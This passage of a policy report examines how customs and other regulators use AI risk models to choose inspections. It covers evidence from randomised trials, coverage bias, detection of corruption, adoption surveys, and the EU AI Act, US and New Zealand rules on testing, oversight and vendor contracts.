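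Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate what other ways of targeting would have achieved. Choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as the targeting actually used. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This is useful for agencies that have never run a randomised programme, because they can predict risk from ordinary records but need a comparison group to estimate the benefit of inspecting. The results of the two rules might differ more in other fields, and no agency tried either rule in this study. Parts of their appendix discuss the validity of the reported injury rates and whether the randomised results apply to other workplaces.

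Such a study would be harder for customs authorities to carry out because importers do not report their own fraud, whereas employers record injuries whether or not an inspector visits. Customs would have to inspect a randomly chosen group of importers, leave a similar group alone, and later inspect random shipments from both. If the first group then made fewer false declarations, the difference would measure the deterrent effect of the earlier inspections.

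### Which polluters a model can find

People who live near a polluting plant are at risk if an inspection programme leaves the plant out. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied prototype risk models for a US Environmental Protection Agency initiative against serious water pollution. They found that the agency made an important choice before any prediction, when it decided which plants the initiative would cover.

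Some wastewater treatment plants have an individual permit, while others operate under a general permit that covers many plants, and states differ in which kind they issue. The initiative would at first leave out plants with general permits, about 40% of the total, according to Stanford University News (2021). Benami and colleagues found that these arbitrary differences in state permitting shifted protection away from areas with larger minority populations.

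For example, suppose two states each have 100 plants, ten of which pollute badly. One state gives individual permits to 90 plants and the other to 30. If the polluters are spread evenly across permit types, the initiative covers nine of them in the first state and three in the second. A perfect model would find all 12, so its recall would be 100% in any test limited to the covered plants, but 60% across all 20 polluters.

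Targeting by risk may still be worthwhile. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites an estimate by Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), based on more than 300,000 facilities, that machine learning could double the number of water violations found with the same number of inspections. The estimate covers the number of violations, not which communities would benefit. Customs managers should also ask about coverage if a model scores full import declarations but not small parcels.

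### Steering declarations in Madagascar

Officials can also defeat a targeting system without changing its risk scores. At Madagascar's main port, the rules required import declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random, so that brokers, who act for importers, could not choose their inspectors. *Corruption in Customs* shows that people manipulated the assignment, and that certain inspectors handled certain brokers' declarations more often than chance would explain.

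The researchers could use the rule to detect this. If assignment is random, each inspector's share of a broker's declarations should be close to that inspector's share of all the work. For example, if ten inspectors have equal workloads and a broker files 200 declarations, each inspector should receive about 20, with a standard deviation (a measure of chance variation) of about four. Chance would not be a credible explanation for one inspector receiving 60.

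An investigator still needs a strict threshold. With 50 such brokers there are 500 broker-inspector pairs, and flagging every pair more than two standard deviations above its expected count would flag about a dozen by chance. A threshold of four standard deviations would rarely flag any by chance.

An unusual pairing may also have an innocent cause, such as an inspector who specialises in textiles, but a specialist should find more fraud. In Madagascar, the declarations whose assignment departed from random carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to report fraud in them and cleared them faster. This combination is much stronger evidence of corruption than the pairings alone.

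The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about 3% of total taxes collected and tied most of it to a few inspectors and brokers. An earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), estimated that the suspect declarations would otherwise have yielded 27% more tax. These estimates are less certain than the pairings because they depend on what an honest inspector would have charged. The lost revenue matters greatly in Madagascar, which collects 48% of its tax revenue at the border.

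Customs then had a third party assign inspectors. The results supported the researchers' detection method, but corruption returned through a new form of manipulation. Moving control of the software to an outside body was therefore not enough. Customs also has to keep checking who can change assignments, who has changed them and which pairings result.

Such corruption could also mislead a predictive model. If a bribed inspector records 60 of a broker's false declarations as honest, the model learns that the broker is safe and selects fewer of its shipments for inspection. The fraud could then continue after the inspector leaves. When customs uncovers such a scheme, it should remove the bribed inspectors' labels from the training data and have other officers examine a sample of the brokers' new shipments.

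In an article on the Madagascar reforms, the World Bank stresses that technical staff who fight corruption need political backing and protection from retaliation.

### A recovery figure from Morocco

Agencies often report a tool's success as a sum of money. For example, iAfrica reports that Moroccan customs used AI and digital risk analysis to audit imports worth nearly 650 million dirhams ($65 million) and recovered close to 50 million ($5 million) in duties, fines and related charges. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Hespress, and customs has published no official statement.

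According to these sources, investigators looked for repeated imports of similar goods at very different prices. They then compared the invoices with customs databases, foreign suppliers' prices and the companies' tax and financial records. This is a sensible way to find false values, but it is unclear how much of the work AI did. The North Africa Post's *Morocco's Customs Authority Charts a Gradual Path Toward AI Adoption* describes an authority that was still preparing its AI strategy and preferred to introduce AI gradually.

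The recovered sum is about 8% of the value of the audited imports. The report does not give the number of audits, the number that found a breach or the duty originally due, so readers cannot calculate the hit rate or the share of unpaid duty recovered. The 8% figure also leaves out the burden of wrong flags. An honest importer may have to spend weeks producing contracts and bank records for an audit that finds nothing and adds nothing to the recovered sum.

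Nor does the figure show what ordinary audits would have recovered. L'Economiste reports that Moroccan customs recovered 326 million dirhams through all its checks after clearance in 2025, up from 206 million in 2024. Even that increase cannot measure the effect of a new tool, because trade, staffing and fraud may also have changed. To measure what a tool adds, customs needs a comparison:

added revenue = revenue from audits the tool selects − revenue from the same number of audits selected the old way − extra costs

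The revenue figures for the tool and the older method should both count only money that customs keeps after appeals. In an invented example, customs collects 50 million dirhams from the tool's selections and later refunds 10 million, while the older method would have brought in 25 million after appeals. If the tool and the additional work cost 5 million, the gain is 10 million, a fifth of the amount first collected.

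The first audits may also look better than later ones, because importers can adapt. Le360's *Fraude douanière* relays a Moroccan newspaper's account of importers who responded to official reference prices by presenting invoices that matched them and settling the real price separately. A tool that looks for unusual prices would not flag such an invoice. Customs could assess the tool more fairly by comparing it with the older method in a randomised trial and publishing the results once the appeals have finished.

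## Surveys: how many authorities use AI and what they lack

Researchers can study a targeting tool closely only if an agency shares its records or agrees to a trial, and few agencies do. Surveys reach many more authorities, so they give a rough idea of how common AI is and what agencies say they need. But agencies often do not reply, and those that do describe their own work and decide for themselves what counts as AI.

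### Customs services

In its Smart Customs Survey, the WCO (2024) asked its 186 members which technologies they used. Of the 116 that replied (62%), 12 had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing it and 45 were considering it. The share of customs services that "use AI" therefore depends on whether the count includes services that have not yet fully deployed it.

| What counts as using AI | Customs services | Share of replies |
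|---|---|---|
| Full deployment only | 12 | 10% |
| Full deployment, pilots and other development | 55 | 47% |
| All of these, plus services considering AI | 100 | 86% |

A looser definition of the technology has a similar effect. *Big data, data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022), a World Trade Organization chapter, reports that around half of customs authorities used "some combination" of the technologies in its title. A service with a large trade database and no predictive model could count as a user in that survey but not in the 2024 one, so the lower 2024 figure does not mean that customs services abandoned AI. The 2024 results also put all AI in one category, so the 12 deployments could include both a model that chooses inspections and a chatbot that answers importers' questions.

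If none of the 70 members that did not reply had deployed AI, the share for the whole membership would be 6%, and if all of them had, it would be 44%. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because services that had deployed AI had more reason to reply. Poorer services did reply, though. East and Southern Africa had the highest response rate, at 79%, compared with 58% in Europe and 50% in North Africa and the Near and Middle East. A similar number of members did not reply to the WCO's annual survey, which received 111 responses, according to Freight News' *WCO publishes annual report 2024 2025 and three year strategic plan*.

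Members also rated each technology for expected impact and difficulty. AI scored 8.63 for impact, second only to big data, and 5.95 for difficulty, slightly below the average of 6.07 for all technologies. Since only 12 services had fully deployed AI, most of the difficulty scores were probably forecasts. A service also learns little from a pilot about keeping a model accurate for years.

The WCO repeated the survey in 2025, but only 61 members replied, so an adoption rate based on those replies alone would cover only a third of the membership. The WCO (2026) reported the number of replies when it opened an online collection of these members' projects. The collection has 91 projects from 55 members (WCO, *7th NCP Plenary Meeting*, 2026). They range from early trials to full use and include technologies other than AI, so the collection is more useful for finding a service to learn from than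 for measuring adoption. The WCO (2026) also used member surveys for an updated study report on new technologies, which its council approved in June 2026.

### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors, which oversee banks, insurers and markets, have answered more detailed questions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes replies from 130 central banks and other financial regulators. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). About 48% of these authorities were exploring AI or not using it, 33% were running pilots and 20% had gone beyond pilots, compared with 40% of financial firms.

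The supervisors most often used or tested AI to look for market misconduct (31%), supervise firms' controls against money laundering and terrorist financing (27%), and protect consumers (25%). These tasks resemble customs targeting because staff have to decide which of many alerts to investigate.

A second survey of a similar group is the State of SupTech Report 2025 ("suptech" is short for supervisory technology). It draws on answers from 148 authorities in 105 countries that year, according to the consultant Lehtmets. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* cites its finding that 67% of authorities were deploying, piloting or exploring AI. The equivalent share in the Cambridge survey is about 92%, including the 40% that National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* lists as still exploring it.

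The figures may differ because the SupTech figure concerns AI in supervision, while the Cambridge survey also covers licensing, policymaking and internal operations. Authorities also judged their own progress, and one may call a project a pilot while another would call it exploration. A customs service that wants to compare itself with others would learn more from a narrower question, such as "Did you use a predictive model to select any of last month's inspections?"

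### Other regulators and public inventories

For regulators outside finance, the OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI across 11 areas of work. Its staff collected them through desk research, discussions with officials and the OECD's own databases, so the review was more likely to include projects that governments had publicised. The OECD accepts that the findings do not generalise to all government AI.

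In this collection, most uses of AI in regulation, policy evaluation and public financial management were isolated pilots. Public services and law enforcement used AI more widely. The obstacles vary by field. Tax administrations face strict rules on access to data, and anti-corruption bodies need a thorough audit trail. Some agencies lack good enough data or have procedures that software cannot easily replace. Many governments are cautious about using AI in decisions or lack the skills to do so. They often introduce tools piecemeal, with nobody responsible for passing lessons from one agency to another.

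The review may undercount older tools. Officials told the OECD that long-established uses of AI may now seem so ordinary that agencies no longer report them, and the OECD thinks this could be most common in fields such as tax. If so, the collection would include a new chatbot but omit a risk model that has selected audits for a decade and affects far more people.

Public inventories list more systems. The European Commission's observatory had recorded nearly 1,500 uses of AI in the public sector by the end of March 2025. It files some of these under economic affairs, which includes transport, agriculture and energy, and about 70% of that group concern regulation or targeted public services. In a database of about 700 systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, compiled by Muñoz-Cadena and colleagues, the largest category is "enforcement", which includes registering data as well as predicting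 breaches and supporting inspections. The OECD would file many of the systems in these two databases under internal operations or oversight, so it could not tell whether its own collection had a higher share of internal uses.

An inventory also gives every system one entry, so a pilot built by six people counts as much as a model that screens all of a country's imports. To help overseers, an entry would need to state which decision the tool affects, how many cases it handles each year, which official is responsible for it, and the date and result of its last test. Requiring a test date would make it hard for an agency to hide that it had never tested the tool.

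### Missing guidelines and the low figure for bias

According to the SupTech survey figures Resch reports, 37% of authorities have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and 3% have written one specifically for their supervisory tools. Only 6% carry out regular ethical audits, and 5% publish reports on how AI affects their decisions.

Resch opens with a stronger claim, that more than half of the authorities turning to AI have no ethical guidelines. The percentages in the article are consistent with this but do not establish it. If they all refer to the whole sample, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. The 33% of authorities that were not even exploring AI may all be among the 37% without a framework. That would leave only 4% of the sample, or 6% of the authorities at least exploring AI, doing so without a framework. The share would be 55% if every authority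 without a framework were at least exploring AI. Finding the actual share would require a table that combines the two answers.

Only 8.1% of authorities named algorithmic bias or discrimination as a challenge. This does not show that their tools are fair, because the question was about barriers to using AI, and an authority that has never looked for bias is unlikely to list it as one. Resch makes a similar point, that risks remain invisible where nobody audits for bias. Managers at the US tax service, for example, could not have identified the racial disparity in audits from their own files.

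The wording of the question also matters. In the Cambridge survey, 41% of financial regulators counted consumer protection and bias among the main risks of AI in finance. That question covered AI across the industry, most of it used by other organisations. Regulators may more readily see bias as a risk in a bank's lending model than as an obstacle to their own projects, although the two surveys also had different respondents.

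### What authorities say they need

The WCO's 2024 survey asked members where they needed help to adopt new technology in general, and let them choose several answers.

| Need | Customs services | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | 97 | 84% |
| Cybersecurity awareness | 74 | 64% |
| IT policy and governance | 72 | 62% |
| Strategic planning and managing change | 71 | 61% |
| Process and governance | 59 | 51% |
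| Database architecture | 58 | 50% |
| Project management | 56 | 48% |
| Ethical considerations | 32 | 28% |

A service may leave an item unticked because it already has the expertise or because it does not consider the subject important. Only 4 of 30 European members named ethical considerations, compared with 11 of 25 in Asia and the Pacific. The answers do not show whether this is because European services had more practice with privacy and discrimination law or because they cared less about the topic.

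The options also leave out much of what oversight requires. The WCO defined technical skills as those needed to implement, maintain and optimise new technology, and an officer's ability to notice a bad risk score does not fit easily under that or any other heading. Performance monitoring falls under "process and governance", along with decisions about what to adopt, so the results don't show how many of the 59 services wanted help with it. The WCO also used the survey to choose which technologies its project would write guidance on, so members who hoped for help had a reason to overstate their needs.

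Financial regulators in the Cambridge survey cited gaps in training (48%), talent (47%), data (46%), and technology and infrastructure (45%) at similar rates. Hiring a few data scientists would therefore not be enough, because they would still need usable data and computing infrastructure. The shortages may be worse in poorer countries. The Star quotes Harish Natarajan of the World Bank as saying that authorities in emerging markets often lack data and skills.

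Another 63% of the regulators found it hard to measure the value of their AI. This is a sign of weak monitoring, because an authority that cannot tell whether a tool improves its work will also struggle to notice when the tool gets worse.

### The capacity that oversight requires

A customs service needs data staff to keep the inspection records in order, test the model, and explain the results to the officers and managers who act on them. Job advertisements tend to neglect the last task. One WCO member wrote in its survey reply that it needed a "mediator" with both business and technical understanding. This could be an experienced inspector who learns enough statistics to tell the data team when an apparent sudden rise in fraud comes from a new way of filling in a form.

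The person who tests a model should not be the one who built it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment, according to Resch. This separation should continue after the model is deployed.

Inspectors need to know what a score predicts, which facts the model does not receive, and roughly how often it is wrong. In the running example, four out of five flagged importers are honest. An officer who believes a flagged importer is probably guilty will treat those honest importers badly and may keep searching until they find a trivial fault. Trainers can check for this belief by asking officers how many of the next 100 flagged shipments they expect to break the rules.

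Such training appears to be rare. Only 12% of authorities in the SupTech survey require training in ethical AI principles for the people who develop and use their tools. A course on principles would not by itself teach officers to question a score. They learn more from past cases in which the model was wrong, provided the trainer also includes cases in which the model was right and the officers were wrong. Officers will also stop raising doubts if nobody senior acts on them, which was McMinn's objection to relying on training.

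#### Clean inspection records

Among SupTech respondents, 64% reported fragmented or inconsistent data. For a targeting model, errors in the recorded outcomes of random inspections are often the most damaging. Suppose officers wrongly record 1% of honest declarations as false, perhaps by ticking the box for a breach when they correct a harmless typing error. If the model selects 500 declarations and 100 contain real breaches, this adds 4 false alarms, and the recorded hit rate rises only from 20% to 20.8%.

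In a random sample of 475 released declarations, however, the same error rate adds about 5 false alarms to the 5 real finds. This nearly doubles the estimate of missed fraud, from 100 declarations to 194, and lowers estimated recall from 50% to 35%, though the model is no worse. Managers might then replace a model that was working well.

As a remedy, a second officer can review every breach recorded in the random sample, which takes little work because there are only about ten files here. The form should also separate fraud, honest mistakes and corrections that do not affect duty or safety. If it has only one box for all three, the data team cannot tell them apart later.

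#### Testing a vendor's product

Many authorities depend on software they did not build. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of financial regulators used internal workflows based on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. Contract terms determine what a vendor must disclose, but the agency still needs people who can test the software and understand the results.

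To test a targeting product, customs needs declarations with known outcomes that the vendor has never seen. Inspections chosen by an older model are not enough because of selective labels. If the test set came entirely from random inspections, 100 false declarations would let the service measure recall to within about ten percentage points. At a fraud rate of 2%, finding those 100 would take around 5,000 inspections, or nearly two years at 50 a week. A service that expects to buy a product in two years would therefore need to start its random inspections now.

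Generative tools need a different test set. For a chatbot on tariff codes, classification specialists could write 200 questions with agreed answers, including some that the tool should refuse or pass to a person. They should keep the questions secret from the vendor and run them again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, since an update can improve most answers but make a few correct ones wrong.

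#### Shared teams for small agencies

A small customs service may have only one analyst, who has to build, check and report on its model. Five neighbouring services in this position could form a shared team. Each analyst would maintain one country's model and test another's, so nobody would be the only person checking their own work. The team could also share code, training cases and the cost of specialist advice.

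It could not share test results in the same way. GraphFC's hit rates differed widely between countries, so every member would still need its own random inspections. The countries would also have to agree on who may see importers' records. One solution is to send the testing software to each country and have it return only the totals, so that the declarations stay in the country where they were filed.

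The WCO has already developed a self-assessment tool for AI readiness, which a Cambodian customs expert presented to other members in 2026. Experts have used it with services that receive WCO assistance. But WCO advice may require more staff than a small service has. Its secretary general, Ian Saunders, said in WAM's *World Customs Organisation lauds UAE approach to adopting modern technologies, customs innovation* (2026) that the standards it recommends often draw on the experience of advanced administrations.

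Financial supervisors can also borrow experts from the private sector. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes short remote secondments in which these experts work with supervisors on a particular project. This gets a tool built quickly, but the expert leaves when the project ends, and the tool needs monitoring for as long as it runs. The authority should therefore assign a permanent employee to work with the expert and take over the tests. Customs would have to choose its experts carefully, because someone from a freight company could learn which shipments the model tends not to flag.

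## Laws and official guidance

A customs authority that uses a model to choose which containers to open has few AI-specific rules to follow, even in the European Union, which has a binding AI Act. Lawmakers have written most of the strict requirements for tools used to assess people, whereas customs models are mostly used to assess goods. Older laws still require authorities to protect personal data, give reasons for their decisions and follow world trade rules on customs value.

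The instruments also differ in legal force. Courts can enforce an EU regulation. A White House memo binds federal agencies until another memo replaces it. New Zealand's guidance for regulators is only advice, though parts of it restate statutory duties.

### Is customs risk analysis high-risk?

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including testing, documentation and human oversight. According to the World Customs Organization report, the high-risk class could include customs systems for risk assessment or fraud detection. However, the text of the law suggests that systems used to assess goods are not high-risk.

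A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. The closest area to customs work is law enforcement, in point 6, which has five entries:

- estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detectors and similar tools
- judging the reliability of evidence
- estimating a person's risk of offending or reoffending
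- profiling people in the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime

A model that ranks shipments by expected unpaid duty does none of these things. Recital 59 of the Act's preamble adds that systems specifically intended for tax and customs authorities to use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A recital only helps to interpret the articles, but this one is consistent with the list.

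The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat customs procedures for import, export and transit as administrative. As an example, they exclude from point 6 a risk management system that estimates how likely goods are to break rules on matters such as food safety, product safety or intellectual property.

*Law Enforcement*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk help site, likewise lists tools that assess consignments as out of scope, even if they take account of an importer's past irregularities or criminal record. But the reason it gives for allowing criminal records concerns a different rule, the ban on predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone, so there is some doubt about a tool that relies heavily on an individual importer's record.

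Customs risk analysis of goods is therefore not high-risk as long as it serves administrative work. A customs tool falls under point 6 only if the authority uses it against crime and the use is on the list. The table applies these tests, and those for border control in point 7, to some typical tools.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks import declarations for checks on duty or product safety | No | Administrative work on goods |
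| Finds weapons in X-ray images of parcels | No | Detects objects |
| Flags unusual shipping routes that may carry trafficked goods | No | Does not profile a person |
| Picks out individuals as smuggling suspects for investigators | Yes | Profiles people in a criminal investigation |
| Judges whether an invoice in a criminal case is a forgery | Yes | Evaluates evidence |
| Scores arriving travellers for security or migration risk | Yes | Appears in point 7, on border control |

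The same software can be classified differently depending on who uses it and for what purpose. A model that compares stamps on certificates of origin is administrative when a clearance officer uses it, but probably high-risk when a criminal investigator uses it to test evidence.

Customs services in some EU countries also investigate crimes, so the Commission looks at the task an authority performs rather than its name. A country can't always avoid the high-risk class by calling its penalties administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts consider how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty can be.

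Adding a human reviewer does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that high-risk systems must meet. It would also assess linked tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so an authority could not avoid the rules by scoring goods in one program and their owner in another.

A customs authority is most likely to end up with a high-risk system by finding a new use for an existing tool. For example, a model might rank declarations by unpaid duty for two years before criminal investigators ask for a list of the individual traders with the highest scores. The tool would then be helping to pick out suspects. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the party that developed it. Managers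 should therefore approve and record each new use of a score.

These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Even that version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national supervisors to follow the Commission.

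Because the list is exhaustive, most models that choose restaurants or factories for inspection also fall outside it. EU lawmakers acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) that tools outside the list can do harm, giving the example of biased risk scores for permits and licences. The regulation allows developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An EU regulator could use this power to run the kind of bias check for which researchers in the United States had to estimate taxpayers' race from names and addresses, but the law does not require it to do so.

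### When the duties start

The same law postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. If a developer follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to comply, so without standards the developer has to prove compliance another way. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

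Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A border agency that introduced a system for scoring travellers in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules applied. Routine retraining on new data would probably not count as a significant design change, though that is open to dispute.

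Some lighter duties already apply. Since August 2026, chatbot developers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). This covers a customs service that builds its own chatbot for importers. Agencies also have a duty to support staff knowledge of AI, whatever the risk level of their tools, including those that rank goods. They originally had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding. An agency could probably meet the new requirement with a short course that doesn't teach officers to question an AI tool's scores.

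### The EU customs reform

A separate reform will change who analyses the risk of goods entering the EU. The new Union Customs Code entered into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). It creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille and a Customs Data Hub, a shared platform that will replace up to 27 national systems. According to Mondaq's *The EU's Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026), the hub will cover e-commerce from July 2028, other traders can join voluntarily from March 2031, and all importers must use it from March 2034.

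The European Commission's 2023 proposal for EU customs reform described a data hub that would combine machine learning and AI with human intervention. The new EU customs authority will analyse the hub's data and identify high-risk consignments that officers should inspect first, according to Politis' *EU Customs Reform Agreed by Council and Parliament*. Cyprus Mail's *Finance minister hails landmark deal to modernise European borders* (2026) reports that national services remain responsible for enforcement and will still carry out their own risk analysis. A national officer may therefore see a container that the EU authority has flagged and the national model has not, or the reverse.

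Pooling data should help with fraud that moves between ports, but a shared model would also learn from differences in how well officers search. Suppose two ports each receive and inspect 1,000 similar consignments, 50 of which are falsely declared. Officers at the first port find 40 of the false declarations, and officers at the second find 20. The pooled data would show a breach rate of 4% at the first port and 2% at the second. The model would then assign fewer inspections to the second port, where officers already miss more false declarations. To correct for this, each country could have a second team re-examine a random sample of inspected goods and report what the first team missed.

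The reform also treats non-EU online platforms as the importers of the goods they sell, a role that previously fell to individual consumers. One platform may sell for thousands of merchants, so its overall record will be of little use in assessing any single parcel. Models that rely on an importer's history will need data on the merchant as well.

Officers need to send their inspection results back to the hub and record when they decline to inspect a flagged consignment. An importer may contest a national decision that began with a flag from Lille, so the national service should make sure in advance that it can get the record behind such a flag.

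### The United States and Canada

In the United States, the main AI rules for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. In April 2025 it replaced its 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI with M-25-21. The new memo set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer people a remedy or appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop any use that fell short unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

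Each agency classifies its own tools. A customs agency could argue that a cargo score is not high-impact because it leads only to an inspection, after which a person decides what to do about the goods. This reading is plausible, but it would leave the choice of whom to inspect outside the minimum practices, much as the EU list does.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, commissioned a study of the same problem, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024). Most of Karanicolas's criticisms also apply to the 2025 memo, which came later. He argues that human review is an unsatisfactory safeguard because it is not always meaningful, and that agencies lack working definitions of "fair", "safe" and "explainable". He adds that risk assessments handle predictable, easily counted harms better than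 unforeseen harms or harms to particular individuals.

Karanicolas recommends that agencies first find out which AI tools they have. A 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States found 157 uses of AI at 64 federal agencies, and the Government Accountability Office later counted more than 1,200 current and planned uses. Karanicolas considers both figures incomplete. He says agencies should then audit the tools they have tried, publish their risk assessments and be willing to retire tools that fail. He would let them withhold enforcement details only if disclosure would clearly do more harm than good. In December 2024, the Conference adopted its own nonbinding recommendation on algorithmic tools in enforcement.

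Karanicolas also points to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, as a useful model. A federal department first assesses a system's risk, and the result determines how many safeguards the system needs. This graded approach avoids the sharp divide in the EU Act, under which a tool has either the full set of high-risk duties or hardly any. But it still relies on the department that wants to use the tool to assess it honestly.

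### New Zealand's guidance for regulators

In May 2026, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation published *Responsible AI in Action*, the most detailed advice written specifically for regulators. It is aimed at senior leaders and ends with a 24-item checklist. Leaders should be able to answer yes to every item before they go ahead with a tool.

The Ministry suggests that regulators set up a governance group to set safeguards that keep decisions traceable, oversee risk assessments, monitor whether staff have the skills they need, and review results over time. It also wants policy, operations, data, privacy, procurement and digital staff to take part in planning. In a customs service, the group should include someone who works at a port, since central staff may not know when officers skip the model's selections.

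The Ministry for Regulation's advice on human review goes further than most. The Ministry warns that automation bias can develop over time as reviewers grow used to a tool, so it recommends regular reviews of how officials use the output, as well as checks of the tool itself. It does not explain how to measure this bias, but customs authorities could add unmarked old cases with known answers to officers' ordinary work.

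Regulators should also be able to adjust, pause or withdraw a tool if risks emerge or the benefits fail to appear. The Ministry advises them to design each pilot so they can stop it without disrupting their core work, and to treat stopping a poor one as a normal outcome. A customs service that uses a targeting model should therefore keep an alternative ready, since it would find the model hard to switch off if its written risk rules were out of date. The service should also decide in advance who can order a pause, at any hour, because a faulty update could release thousands of parcels overnight.

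People affected by an AI-supported decision should be able to appeal to a human. This guidance is partly based on law. Under section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982, a person can ask how a regulator reached a decision about them, so the regulator needs a record of the part AI played. The Ministry also asks regulators to consider Māori interests early and to treat data about Māori people, land and culture as taonga (something treasured).

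The guidance is weakest on targeting. It lists sorting applications by risk indicators among the lower-risk tasks best suited to AI, because an official still makes the final decision. But the US tax audits showed that selection alone can burden one group far more than others. A regulator that followed this advice too readily might give too little attention to selection, the stage where a model has the most influence.

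The Ministry also wants staff to question AI output with some understanding of how the system produced it, yet it cites a 2025 census in which 67% of public servants had never tried AI for work.

### Contracts with vendors

The regulator remains responsible for a decision even if a company built the tool, so the contract has to give the regulator enough control. The Ministry for Regulation recommends that regulators ask for evidence from similar deployments and find out how the vendor tests and updates its model before they sign. If the tool will inform decisions about people's rights, the vendor should be able to explain the tool's output in terms that officials understand. If the vendor can't do this, the tool may be unsuitable even if it works well elsewhere.

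The Ministry also lists terms for the contract, including audit rights, exit plans and protection against price rises. The table suggests what some of them could mean for a customs targeting tool.

| Term | What customs could require |
|---|---|
| Performance | A minimum recall at a fixed number of inspections, measured with random inspections |
| Audit | The right to test the tool on cases the vendor has never seen, and to let public auditors do the same |
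| Updates | Notice of each new version, with the old one available until the new one passes the tests |
| Records | Every score, its main reasons and the model version, in a format that other software can read |
| Exit | Return of all data, help with the changeover and deletion of the vendor's copies |
| Price | A cap on increases during the contract |

The performance measure needs the most care, because a vendor paid by its hit rate could recommend only its surest cases and leave most of the fraud undetected. Setting a fixed number of inspections prevents this.

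Audit rights matter because vendors seldom let customers see how a model works internally. The Ministry accepts this and advises regulators to focus on what the system produces in practice. Customs can do that only if the contract allows it to run its own tests and publish the results, because some software licences forbid publication.

Exit terms in the contract protect future competition. If a customs authority changes vendors and keeps its inspection results but not the old model's scores, it cannot compare the new model with the old one. The vendor also should not keep importers' data to train products for other clients, since the data may include trade secrets.

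### The instruments compared

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the main EU duties, which are in Articles 8 to 27 of the AI Act. Later articles cover registration and explanations. The table compares these rules with the US memo and New Zealand's advice.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk tools | US memo M-25-21, high-impact tools | New Zealand guidance, any AI a regulator uses |
|---|---|---|---|
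| Testing before use | Developer tests the system; public bodies assess its effect on fundamental rights | Testing and an impact assessment | Risk assessment, bias check and a reversible pilot |
| Monitoring | Developer and user both monitor it | Ongoing monitoring for performance and harm | A plan to track performance, drift and errors |
| Human review | Overseers can override it and know about automation bias | Human oversight and trained operators | An authorised person decides; regular checks on the reviewers |
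| Notice and appeal | Notice to people affected and a right to an explanation, with exceptions | A remedy or appeal | Clarification from, or appeal to, a human |
| Publication | Entry in an EU database, in a non-public section for policing and borders | Public inventory of AI uses | Openness about AI's role, in no set form |

None of the three requires random inspections or a published estimate of recall, so an agency could comply with any of them and still not know how much fraud its model misses.

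A customs service could publish more about its model without helping smugglers. It could release the date of the last test, the number of shipments the model flagged and a range for recall, while keeping its risk criteria secret. Smugglers could not use national figures to work out which route to take.

### Binding duties or flexible guidance

According to the World Customs Organization report, legislation offers certainty and enforcement but can be rigid and slow to adapt, while guidance is easy to update but agencies may apply it unevenly. The report advises customs services to borrow good practices from places with strict rules, even if their own country has none.

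The case for binding duties is strongest where oversight conflicts with the agency's interests. Random inspections reduce revenue in the short term, and publishing test results can embarrass managers. An agency under pressure will be tempted to drop both if they are optional. Guidance also gives importers no right to demand a record or an explanation, though another law might.

Recent experience partly supports the case for flexibility. EU lawmakers had to postpone their rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, partly because the standards were late, whereas New Zealand's Ministry can revise its advice whenever practice changes. A binding law must also define what it covers, and the EU's leaves out most targeting of goods. But rules that are easy to change can also be short-lived. The US budget office replaced its 2024 memo after about a year, less time than an agency might need to build a useful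 random sample.

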